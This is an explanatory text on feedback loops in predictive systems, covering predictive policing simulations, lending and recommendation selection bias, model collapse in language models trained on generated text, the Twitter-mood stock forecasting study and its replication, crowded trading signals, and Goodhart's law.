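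However, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour and grows at its average rates, the second district reaches 90% of patrols only after roughly 35 billion recorded crimes. Over any period that matters to a police force, early luck affects patrols far more than a one-point difference in crime does, and the district with less crime could easily get most of the patrols.

The feedback loop works faster when the districts' crime rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each ball in their urn model represented a record and had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols in proportion to its crime, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

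Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents of every district report crime at its true rate.

### Discounting the crimes that patrols find

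If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and the districts have equal crime rates, nine tenths of the discovered crimes will come from A. Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The records then grow equally fast, because

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9.

When crime rates are unequal, the same rule makes the records grow in proportion to those rates. The rule applies only to crimes that officers discover, since reported crimes don't depend on where patrols go.

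In the Oakland urn simulations, the corrected share of patrols settled around the right value, whether the busiest district was paired with the second busiest or with a randomly chosen one. Ensign and colleagues then applied the correction to PredPol's inputs without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around the true ratio.

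The correction itself causes some of the noise, because it discards 82% of the discovered crimes when patrols are split 90–10 and crime rates are equal. It also relies on knowing how likely officers were to visit each district, and on officers finding crime at its true rate there. If they look harder for crime in one district than in the other, the corrected records will still be biased.

### Whether real policing works like the simulations

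PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or drug offences to make its forecasts (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also contained incidents that did not lead to an arrest. She added that any police record is uneven if some neighbourhoods get more patrols or call the police more often.

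Akpinar and colleagues tested the second possibility with simulated crimes based on a survey of victims in Bogotá. Their forecasts used only crimes that victims reported. Predicted hotspots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts with higher reporting. The simulation supports Lum's point about biased records, but it contains no feedback from patrols. Forecasts based on victims' reports can therefore be wrong even without the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

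Another objection is that patrols may prevent crime. If they do, fewer crimes enter the records of a patrolled area, its forecast falls, and the patrols move elsewhere. Trial results vary on how much patrols reduce crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction, and one in Pittsburgh that reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hotspots. Officers in the Pittsburgh trial made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, too few to create much of a feedback loop through arrest records.

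The best-known field test of bias is reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), by researchers connected to PredPol. The trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The map was chosen at random, and officers did not know which kind they had. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and their arrests per crime were similar or lower.

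The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether arrests were skewed under both methods. It also provides little evidence about runaway feedback. The two methods alternated from day to day, so crimes found under one could enter the records available to the other, and no division ran for years on forecasts shaped only by its own past patrols.

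A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts, and hardly any public data exists on whether they did. The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies and found that the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had higher proportions of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdictions around them. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or followed them without making extra arrests. Only one department provided more than a few days of data on its responses, and those records were suspiciously sparse.

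Even a record of patrols would not show whether the forecasts were right. If an officer goes to a predicted location and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excluded visited locations from its analysis of Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 1% of the predictions there were right, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

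Without predictive policing software, police would still have to choose where to patrol, and older methods use the same records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the software with older methods in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols under PredPol's algorithm and under two versions of hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes. In the simulation, one officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, and three officers had an 87.5% chance.

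PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five it also had the smallest gap in average police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period, but in five settings that gap grew fastest under short-memory hot-spot policing. In some settings the loop shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods. Feedback magnifies whatever imbalance the local records contain, and this differs between Baltimore and Oakland.

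### Loans refused and videos never shown

A bank's records are even more selective than a police force's, which include crimes reported by the public. The bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $600 on each default, so it needs a repayment rate of about 86% to break even. Its model estimates that applicants without a credit history repay 80% of the time, so the bank rejects them all, even though 90% would repay. Retraining will not correct the estimate, however many years of data the bank collects, because the data will include no loans to these applicants.

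Overestimating the repayment rate is an easier mistake to discover. If the model estimated 90% and the true rate was 80%, the bank would lend, lose money and learn from the defaults. A lender that retrains only on its own loans therefore tends to correct estimates that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring has the same structure, since an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them.

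On a video or music platform, users can click only on what the platform shows them. Suppose people would click on a new song 12% of the time, but the first 20 listeners all ignore it, which has a probability of about 8%. A platform that ranks songs by their click rate so far and stops showing those at the bottom will drop the new song and keep an established one that people click on 10% of the time.

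The result that better videos eventually overtake worse ones when a platform keeps retraining depends on an assumption. Hardt allows predictions to change how often each kind of video appears, but assumes that no kind disappears altogether, because a video's quality can't correct its ranking once nobody is watching it.

### Exploration, reweighting and their costs

The direct remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes going against the model's recommendation to observe the result. The bank could approve 100 randomly chosen applicants without a credit history. If 90 repay, it earns $3,000 and learns that it was wrong to refuse this group. If only 80 repay, it loses $4,000 and confirms that its model was right.

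Exploration often leaves some people worse off while others benefit from the better model. In the second case, the bank loses money, and twenty people default on loans they would not otherwise have received, which may damage their credit records. A platform that explores shows some users poor videos for the benefit of new creators and later viewers. If a police force explores, residents of districts with little recorded crime get more patrols, along with any stops and searches that follow, while other districts have fewer officers to answer calls.

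Exploration produces few examples of the cases it is meant to cover, so the owner usually combines it with *reweighting*, which weights each observed case in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. Suppose 2,000 people without a credit history apply for loans and the bank approves one in 20 at random. Each of the 100 approved applicants then counts as 20 people, so if 90 repay, the bank estimates that 1,800 of the 2,000 would have repaid. Without the weights, those 100 loans would make up less than 2% of a training set that also held 5,000 loans to ordinary customers, and a simple model might barely adjust to them.

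Ensign and colleagues note that their policing correction is a version of this method, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. Their correction discards some cases from heavily patrolled places, whereas reweighting would keep them all but give them less weight. Neither version can account for a group that had no chance of being observed. A small chance of being observed also makes the estimate unstable, since one extra default among the bank's 100 borrowers counts as 20. Approving more applicants would reduce that error, but it would also raise the cost of the experiment if the applicants were as risky as the model predicted.

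### Language models that learn from generated text

Language models learn by predicting text, much of it collected from the web. People publish what these models write, and some of that output becomes training examples for later models.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced more repetition and nonsense, a decline the researchers called *model collapse*. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when later models received 10% of the original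 articles than when they received none.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences sampled from the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the phrase. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would then never write it again. Over five generations, about 73% of such phrases would disappear. Real language models can produce phrases they have not seen, so they would not lose them in exactly this way, but the same sampling error affects anything rare.

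Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally delete their old data when they train a new model. They tested both replacing the data with each new model's output and adding that output to the original data. Language models trained on short children's stories got worse when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the stories accumulated. The "real" stories in this test had themselves come from larger language models, so the experiment measures drift from the starting collection rather than from human writing.

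A simpler task shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each model only estimates an average, and each generation adds one batch of data of the same size. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Error if each batch replaces the last | Error if batches accumulate | Real share of the accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 20% |
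| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds a full new sampling error to the old ones. When the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so it adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first batch's squared error, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit here, but the hundredth model is no better than the first and has to process 100 times as much data.

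Hardt's analysis of language models examines a different danger, that an early model's mistakes will persist. It assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so each new model exactly reproduces the mixture of text it learns from. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output does not change, and collapse of the kind Shumailov and colleagues observed cannot occur because there is no sampling error to cause it.

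In Hardt's first case, each model learns from a mixture of fresh real text and the latest model's output, with all older text discarded. If 10% of the mixture is real, each round removes 10% of the remaining gap between the model and real text, so less than a tenth of the gap is left after 22 rounds. The gap still vanishes eventually if the real share shrinks slowly enough, as with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks faster, as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

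In the second case, the developer keeps all earlier data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend, but also adds fresh real text in every round. The gap still vanishes, but much more slowly, because the early model's output stays in the collection. If 10% of each addition is real, halving the gap takes roughly 1,000 rounds, compared with seven in the first case. Keeping old data therefore protects against new errors building up but makes old ones harder to remove. A developer who suspects that the early generated text was poor would do better to delete it and keep the real data.

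To do that, the developer has to know which text people wrote, and most text on the web carries no reliable label. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 10% of a collection, only about 6% of the collection is machine-written, and people wrote nearly half of the flagged pages. Deleting all the flagged pages would remove most of the generated text, but also some of the human text that keeps the loop stable. The loss would be worse if the detector tended to flag unusual human writing, because repeated training loses rare material first.

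## Forecasting markets from social-media posts

In 2011 Derwent Capital Markets, a London hedge fund firm, began trading on the mood of Twitter posts. Its fund closed within a year. The idea came from *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010), which reported that a program using Twitter's mood could predict with about 87% accuracy whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, would rise or fall.

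### Measuring the mood of Twitter

Bollen and colleagues collected 9.9 million tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008. They kept only those in which people seemed to describe themselves, with phrases such as "I feel" or "I'm", and dropped any that contained a link.

The researchers scored these tweets in two ways. First, they used an existing program, OpinionFinder, to compare the number of tweets containing positive words with the number containing negative ones. Second, for a finer measure, they expanded the 72 words in a psychological mood questionnaire to 964 terms by checking which words tend to appear together on the web. They used this list to give each day a score for six moods: calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy.

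The scores responded to public events. Calm dropped the day before the presidential election of 4 November 2008 and recovered on election day, and happiness jumped on Thanksgiving. But the team acknowledges that it had no independent measure of the public's mood to compare with the scores.

### What a Granger test shows

To find out whether mood helped predict the index, Bollen and colleagues used a *Granger causality* test, which compares two models. One predicts today's change in the index from its own past changes. The other adds past mood:

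today's change = constant + weighted sum of past changes + weighted sum of past mood scores.

If the second model fits better by more than chance would explain, mood "Granger-causes" the index. Despite the name, this means only that past mood contains information about the index that past changes in the index do not.

Mood could pass the test without influencing anyone's trades. Suppose bad economic news comes out every few weeks on a Friday evening. Twitter users become anxious at once, but the index cannot fall until the market opens on Monday. Anxiety then comes before the fall every time, although the news caused both. Bollen and colleagues say that they were not testing actual causation.

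They ran the test on each of the seven mood series, using data from 28 February to 3 November 2008 and between one and seven days of past mood. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one observed if mood had no relation to the index. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Only calm met that standard, with values between 0.013 and 0.036 when the model used two to five days of past mood.

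This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team ran 49 tests. Even if all seven series were unrelated to the index and to each other, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed at any given number of days. The four significant results for calm are also not independent, because a test with three days of past mood reuses the data from a test with two.

### Thirteen days out of fifteen

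The famous accuracy figure comes from a separate experiment with a neural network. Bollen and colleagues trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They chose those weeks because the market had calmed and there were no unusual public events.

| Information given to the network | Days with the right direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past three days of the index | 11 of 15 | 73.3% |
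| The same, plus OpinionFinder's score | 11 of 15 | 73.3% |
| The same, plus calm | 13 of 15 | 86.7% |
| The same, plus calm and happy | 12 of 15 | 80.0% |
| The same, plus calm and sure | 7 of 15 | 46.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy as 87.6%, and much of the press repeated that number. It must be an error, probably two swapped digits, because no whole number of correct days out of 15 gives that percentage.

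Coin tosses would get at least 13 of 15 days right only 0.37% of the time. But the network got 11 days right without any tweets, so adding mood data gained two days. A model with that accuracy (73.3%) in the long run would get at least 13 days right in about one 15-day period in five. The team also tried eight sets of inputs, and the headline figure comes from the best one.

### The replication

Several researchers failed to find the effect in later data, but traders may have read the paper and used up the opportunity by then. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, avoided this problem by going back to 2008. They bought tweets from Twitter that contained the original phrases, and estimated that they had 90% of the original data because users had since deleted the rest.

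Lachanski and Pav could not rebuild the mood score exactly because the original tool was proprietary and its makers gave no meaningful answer to requests for help, which began in 2012. They instead made their own lists of calm and anxious words and chose a measure whose graph resembled the published one. They tested it on the original period and on a longer one that began in July 2007.

| Days of past mood in the model | p-value, original window | p-value, extended window |
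|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the original window, mood appeared somewhat related to the index, though only one of the five p-values was below 0.05. In the extended window, the relation disappeared. Even these p-values overstate the evidence for the theory, because Lachanski and Pav tried three ways of treating weekend tweets and reported the lowest p-value each time. A second measure, from a standard software package, was not significant at the 0.05 level in either window.

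They then used the models to predict 40 later trading days, from 4 November to the end of December 2008. When they trained on the extended window, adding mood to a linear model raised its accuracy from 60% to 62.5%, or one more day predicted correctly. Adding it to a more flexible model lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. None of the changes they tested was a statistically significant improvement.

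Lachanski and Pav also examined how Bollen and colleagues had rescaled their mood scores. The rescaling compared each day's score with the average over a window that included later days, which can make mood seem to predict prices when it only reacts to them. Suppose calm is usually 10 and rises to 13 on any day when the market rises. On the day before such a rise, calm is still 10, but the average over that day and the days on either side of it is 11. The rescaled score is therefore −1, so an unusually low score tends to come before a rise. It isn't clear whether the original Granger tests used rescaled scores. The neural network did not, so this flaw cannot explain the 13 correct days.

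There is still a small chance that the original tool detected something that the replication's word lists missed. But a strategy that was right 86.7% of the time would be extraordinarily profitable. Lachanski and Pav cite a simulation in which it had a Sharpe ratio (a standard measure of return relative to risk) above eight, far higher than that of any published market-timing strategy. They suspect that the tool happened to fit noise in one stretch of 2008.

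### The Derwent fund

Derwent hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and, according to Lachanski and Pav, raised tens of millions of dollars. The Next Web's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012), relaying the Financial Times, reports that Derwent "quietly liquidated" the fund a month after its launch in 2011, but Lachanski and Pav say only that it shut within a year. They explain that the date is hard to establish because Derwent then reused the fund's name for a platform that sold its mood data to individual traders. The two ventures together seem to have lasted less than a year from the start of trading, and the company's assets sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

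The fund's closure is poor evidence about whether the signal worked. The fund reportedly gained 1.86% in its only month, more than the market, and its founder blamed the closure on the difficulty of selling hedge funds to investors. One month of returns is also too little to judge the method.

### Information, reaction or buying

Suppose mentions of a share double and its price is 5% higher a week later. There are three possible explanations, and all three can be true at once. Posters may have noticed something true about the company before other investors did, in which case the price should stay up. The price may have started rising first and prompted the posts, in which case the posts add nothing to a forecast that already uses past prices. Or readers may have bought the share because of the posts, in which case purchases by small investors should follow the posts, and the price may fall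 back when the buying stops.

There is good evidence that posts react to events and share prices. Bollen, Pepe and Mao (2009), in *Modeling public mood and emotion*, found that economic, political and cultural events had an immediate effect on Twitter's mood. University of Colorado Boulder's *Market mood swings* describes a working paper on optimism and attention in millions of posts on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha from 2013 to 2021. Share prices tended to rise just before days of high optimism and then fall over the next few weeks. They tended to fall before days of high attention and kept falling afterwards. For the market as a whole, a surge of posts came before lower returns, the opposite of what the trading firm assumes about its one share.

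Kmak and colleagues ran Granger tests in both directions between social-media comments and share prices for the first three months of 2021, when small investors drove up the shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, and AMC, a cinema chain. Changes in GameStop's price helped predict the number of comments (p = 0.041), and comments helped predict changes in its price (p = 0.018). For AMC, there was strong evidence that price changes helped predict comments (p = 0.0007), but the reverse relation was not significant (p = 0.082). Comments were much more closely related to price changes on the same day, with p-values of 0.0003 or less for both shares. A trader can't profit from that relation without knowing the day's comments before the day is over.

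*The Rise of Reddit*, by Hu, Jones and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that posts lead to buying. They studied WallStreetBets from 2020 to 2023 and measured how positive its users were about each share each week. They separated persistent posters with fixed opinions from ordinary users, who made up about 90% of the total. When ordinary users became more positive about a share, small investors bought more of it the following week. The effect was about four times as large for the 10% of shares whose posters attracted the most commenters.

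Returns followed a similar pattern. Among those widely discussed shares, when ordinary users' tone rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), returns over the next week were 0.2 percentage points a day higher. Across all shares, they were only 0.01 points a day higher.

Hu and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the idea that posts carry information. If they did, the tone of persistent posters who discussed a company's finances should have predicted its returns best. Over the full sample, their tone did not significantly predict returns, but that of ordinary users did. The comparison is rough, because the study classed a poster as "rational" for using even one financial term and avoiding the slogan "YOLO" (you only live once). However, the higher returns in widely discussed shares lasted several weeks without reversing, which could mean that the posts contained real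 news that the market absorbed slowly, or that the buying continued.

The relation between tone and returns also reversed. In 2020, a more positive tone among ordinary users preceded slightly lower returns, but from March 2021 it preceded higher ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the GameStop episode led investors to take the forum seriously. A model trained on 2020 data would have gotten the direction of this relation wrong for the next three years.

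### Scoring posts with language models

Poor measurement might explain some of these weak results. A word list can't recognise sarcasm, and on WallStreetBets an insult may be a recommendation to buy. In *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, Kilian and Kleffmann (2026) tested whether a language model would do better. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate about 623,000 posts and comments on GameStop, AMC and Nokia from November 2020 to May 2022. It rated each one for emotional tone, whether it favoured buying, sarcasm and relevance to the share. They compared these ratings with those from VADER, an established word-list program.

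Neither method reliably predicted whether a share would rise the next day. The AUC, the measure of discrimination from the hospital example, ranged from 0.46 to 0.53 for the language model's scores, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. VADER's scores produced the highest AUC in the comparison, 0.57.

Kilian and Kleffmann also combined the ratings into one index:

post's score = (tone + support for buying) × relevance × (1 − sarcasm) × ln(1 + net upvotes).

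For AMC, a high daily average of this index preceded lower returns the next day, and this relation accounted for 8.3% of the variation in returns. On the same day, however, the index and the return rose together. This pattern is more consistent with posts reacting to a jump in price, or with purchases pushing the price too high for a day, than with posts revealing lasting good news.

The index gave some warning of extreme rises in AMC. An unusually high value preceded an extreme rise in 8 of 40 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. For GameStop the figure was 3 of 32, close to chance, and for Nokia it was 12 of 136, compared with about nine expected by chance.

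The index may have hidden part of the signal because its formula adds the ratings for tone and support for buying. The researchers had rated the two separately because an angry post can still urge people to hold a share. An angry post with a tone of −0.6 and support for buying of 0.9 contributes 0.3 to the index, while a cheerful post with a tone of 0.6 and the same support for buying contributes 1.5.

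Other features of the test could have made the index look better than it was. Kilian and Kleffmann grouped posts by calendar day, so a comment written at 8 p.m. about that evening's news counted as a predictor of a return that had begun at the 4 p.m. close. They warn that, for this reason, the results are not true forecasts. The language model was also built years after the GameStop episode, and its training data may have included accounts of how it ended, which no trader had in 2021.

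### What false headlines reveal

In ordinary data, the effect of posts on prices is hard to separate from the effect of the news behind them. A false headline comes closer to an experiment because no real event is behind it. If prices jump when it appears and return to their earlier level when someone denies it, people or programs must have traded on the headline itself.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within a few minutes and recovered within a few more, once it was clear the report was false.

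On 7 April 2025, a false report that the Trump administration was considering a 90-day pause in its new tariffs spread on X (formerly Twitter) and then on financial television. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had been down by as much as 4.7% that morning. It rose to a gain of 3.4%, then lost that gain within minutes of the White House's denial. The full swing is an upper limit on the report's effect, since prices were volatile all morning. It was reasonable to think that such a pause would matter. Two days later the administration did pause most of the tariffs, and the index rose by 9.5%.

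Price records alone cannot show how much of either move came from automated trading. Nobody can read a tweet and sell in a tenth of a second, so precise records of when each order was placed could establish a minimum share for programs. But a program that sells because prices are falling may never have processed the tweet. Other programs constantly offer to buy and sell, and if they withdraw their offers, a fall can deepen even though they have sold nothing. In 2025 the report took several minutes to get from social media to television, so human traders also had time to act on it.

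Both episodes show that a post can briefly move the whole market. They are weaker evidence that a model can forecast the market from mood or mentions, because each headline made a specific claim with obvious consequences for prices, and enthusiastic comments about GameStop don't.

### When mentions and prices drive each other

If posts lead to buying and price rises lead to posts, several firms' programs can together drive the same loop that the trading firm's own purchases could start. The size of the rise depends on the strength of the two links. Suppose a popular post brings 100 extra mentions of a share on Monday, and the programs buy in response on Tuesday morning. If their orders raise the price by 0.25% for every 100 extra mentions, and each 1% rise brings 200 more mentions, Tuesday's 0.25% rise brings 50 more mentions. Those raise the price by another 0.125% on Wednesday, which brings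 25 more. As this continues, the total rise approaches 0.5%, twice what it would be without the feedback.

A model trained on data from these days would learn that each extra mention comes before a gain of 0.0025%, close to the 0.002% that the trading firm found in its own training data. The relation would be real, and the forecasts might pass every test on past data, even if no poster knew anything about the company. But the relation would disappear if the programs stopped trading. The firm's first model could therefore have learned the behaviour of other firms' programs before the firm's own program had placed any orders.

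The GameStop episode probably contained a loop of this kind, with people doing much of the buying. The share closed at $17.25 on 4 January 2021 and at $325 on 29 January, then fell back to about $40 in February. Kmak and colleagues interpret their two-way Granger results as a feedback loop, but they had only about 60 trading days of data, and short sellers also drove up the price. *Short sellers*, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, had bet heavily against GameStop. As the price rose, many had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher still.

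Short sellers normally help limit such loops by selling when they think a price is too high. But GameStop made it clear how dangerous it could be to bet against shares that forum users were excited about. Hu and colleagues found that short selling in the most widely discussed shares fell after users became more positive.

There is evidence that posts affect small investors' purchases and that prices affect posts. But none of these studies identifies which purchases came from programs that read the forum, so the strength of the automated link is unknown.

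### How trading can remove a signal

Trading on a signal can also destroy its value. Suppose a busy day on the forum really is followed by a 0.3% rise the next day. Traders who notice the mentions in the afternoon will buy before the market closes, pushing the price up until most of the expected gain is gone. The price still rises by 0.3%, but mostly on the day of the posts, so the next day's return is close to zero.

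Whether trading strengthens or weakens a signal depends partly on when the orders arrive. The trading firm measures returns from one day's close to the next and buys in the morning, so its own orders raise the return it is trying to predict. Rivals who buy the previous afternoon raise the starting price and lower that return. If they push the price up by 0.5% when only 0.3% was justified, the next day's return will be about −0.2%, and a retrained model will learn that mentions come before a fall. AMC's same-day gains and next-day losses would fit this explanation, but they would fit a simple overreaction by small investors equally well.

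The best-known measurements of this decay concern signals other than social-media posts. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do well. They compared the returns from trading on each one during the years the original study covered, between the end of those data and publication, and after publication.

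| Period | Average change in return | Return on a strategy that first earned 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | none | 1.00% |
| After those years, before publication | −26% | 0.74% |
| After publication | −58% | 0.42% |

The first drop happened before most investors could have read the research. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that could be due to *data mining*, which is when researchers find patterns that exist only by luck in the data they searched. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signal and traded on it. McLean told Fortune (2012) that such trading brings prices closer to what the companies are worth, leaving less profit for the next person who uses the strategy.

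The decline was larger for signals that had looked most profitable. This fits the trading explanation, since big profits attract more traders, but luck would produce the same pattern because the most impressive results tend to be the luckiest. Stronger evidence for the trading explanation is that returns remained higher for strategies concentrated in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where competitors would find it most expensive to remove the profit.

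On average, the published signals kept some of their value. A signal that anyone can compute from a public forum may lose its value faster, but McLean and Pontiff's figures don't show how much faster. This kind of decay is no defense of the claim about Twitter's mood, because Lachanski and Pav found no reliable effect even in 2008, two years before the paper appeared.

### Many traders with similar models

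A firm that tests its model alone sees only that model's effect on prices, which may be tiny. If other firms use similar models, their orders arrive together, and the loop between mentions and prices can quickly make their combined effect matter. For example, each firm's buying might raise the price by only 0.05% for every 100 extra mentions, while a 1% rise still draws 200 more mentions.

| Firms using the signal | First day's rise after 100 extra mentions | Extra mentions that follow | Total rise |
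|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 10 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.40% | 80 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.45% | 90 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 0.60% | 120 | no limit |

The total rise is nine times as large with five firms as with one, and going from eight firms to nine more than doubles it. With 12 firms, each round of mentions is larger than the one before, so the rise continues until the firms run out of money or other investors sell to them. The numbers are invented, and real traders would react to one another, but the example shows why a firm cannot judge the risk from the size of its own orders.

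Evidence from real markets is less direct. McLean and Pontiff found that once a signal was published, the returns from trading on it moved more closely with the returns from other published signals, as would happen if the same investors were trading on all of them. Language models may increase the overlap in trades among firms that use posts, because firms that send the same posts to the same model with similar instructions will get similar scores, including the same mistakes about sarcasm.

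Similar strategies can also cause trouble when traders sell. In August 2007, a number of hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost heavily within a few days, although the market as a whole moved much less. The usual explanation is that one large fund had to sell in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that the other funds held, and their losses led them to sell as well. Funds keep their holdings secret, so this account relies largely on reconstructions. The secrecy also prevents a firm from finding out in advance how many others would be selling alongside it.

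## People who adapt to a score, and Goodhart's law

Traders who act on a signal can unintentionally erode its predictive value. When a model's predictions determine what people get, the people whose behaviour supplies the signal have a more direct reason to change it. For example, a borrower who learns that a lender favours people who make many phone calls can make more calls. Researchers call changing behaviour to get a better prediction or score *strategic adaptation*. The damage this does to a measure is usually called Goodhart's law, though the law also covers other kinds of damage and began as a remark about central banking.

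### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Governments at the time hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, because money and spending had moved together. Goodhart argued that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about audits of British universities. It applies to exam results or hospital waiting times as well as to money. It is also more absolute than Goodhart's version, which described only a tendency, and a measure can lose some accuracy and still be worth using.

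Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, probably predates Goodhart's law, since versions of it date from 1969. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the law is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" the number attracts and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, if a school teaches only what the exam covers, its results become misleading and its pupils learn less.

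In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the related argument, now called the Lucas critique, that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people change their plans when the policy changes. Suppose households saved most of a one-off tax rebate. If the government makes the rebate annual, it can't assume they will save most of it again, because they now expect the money every year. These households aren't cheating or trying to influence a measure. Lucas proposed modelling how people make decisions instead of extrapolating from their behaviour under the old policy.

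### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. They distinguish four variants, all of which can affect the trading firm. The firm wants to find shares that many people are about to buy, and it uses the mention count as its proxy. Suppose it now follows 1,000 shares and buys the ones with the highest counts.

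*Regressional Goodhart* comes from ordinary noise. Let M be a share's mention count, measured from its usual level, and let G be the real interest in buying it:

M = G + noise.

If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected interest behind a given count is

expected G = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise).

When interest and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a count of 10 implies an expected interest of 5. This also follows from symmetry, since interest and noise have the same distribution and add up to 10, so each contributes half on average. The noise averages zero over all shares, but a firm that picks shares with high counts also picks shares with high noise.

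*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since the firm can apply the formula and expect 5. A line fitted by regression already includes the discount. If every count is equally noisy, the share with the highest count is still the best choice, but the ranking can change when some counts are noisier than others. If a share's noise has three times the variance of its real interest, a count of 10 implies real interest of only 2.5. A share with equal variances and a count of 6 is a better choice, because its count implies 3.

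The discount is mild because normally distributed noise rarely takes extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when extreme noise is more common than extreme values of the goal, higher readings among the highest values of the proxy can go with lower values of the goal. Suppose real interest produces about 100 mentions a day and very rarely more than 160, but on one day in 100 a joke about the share spreads and adds 1,000. A count of 160 then indicates unusually strong interest, while a count of 1,100 probably reflects average interest plus the joke.

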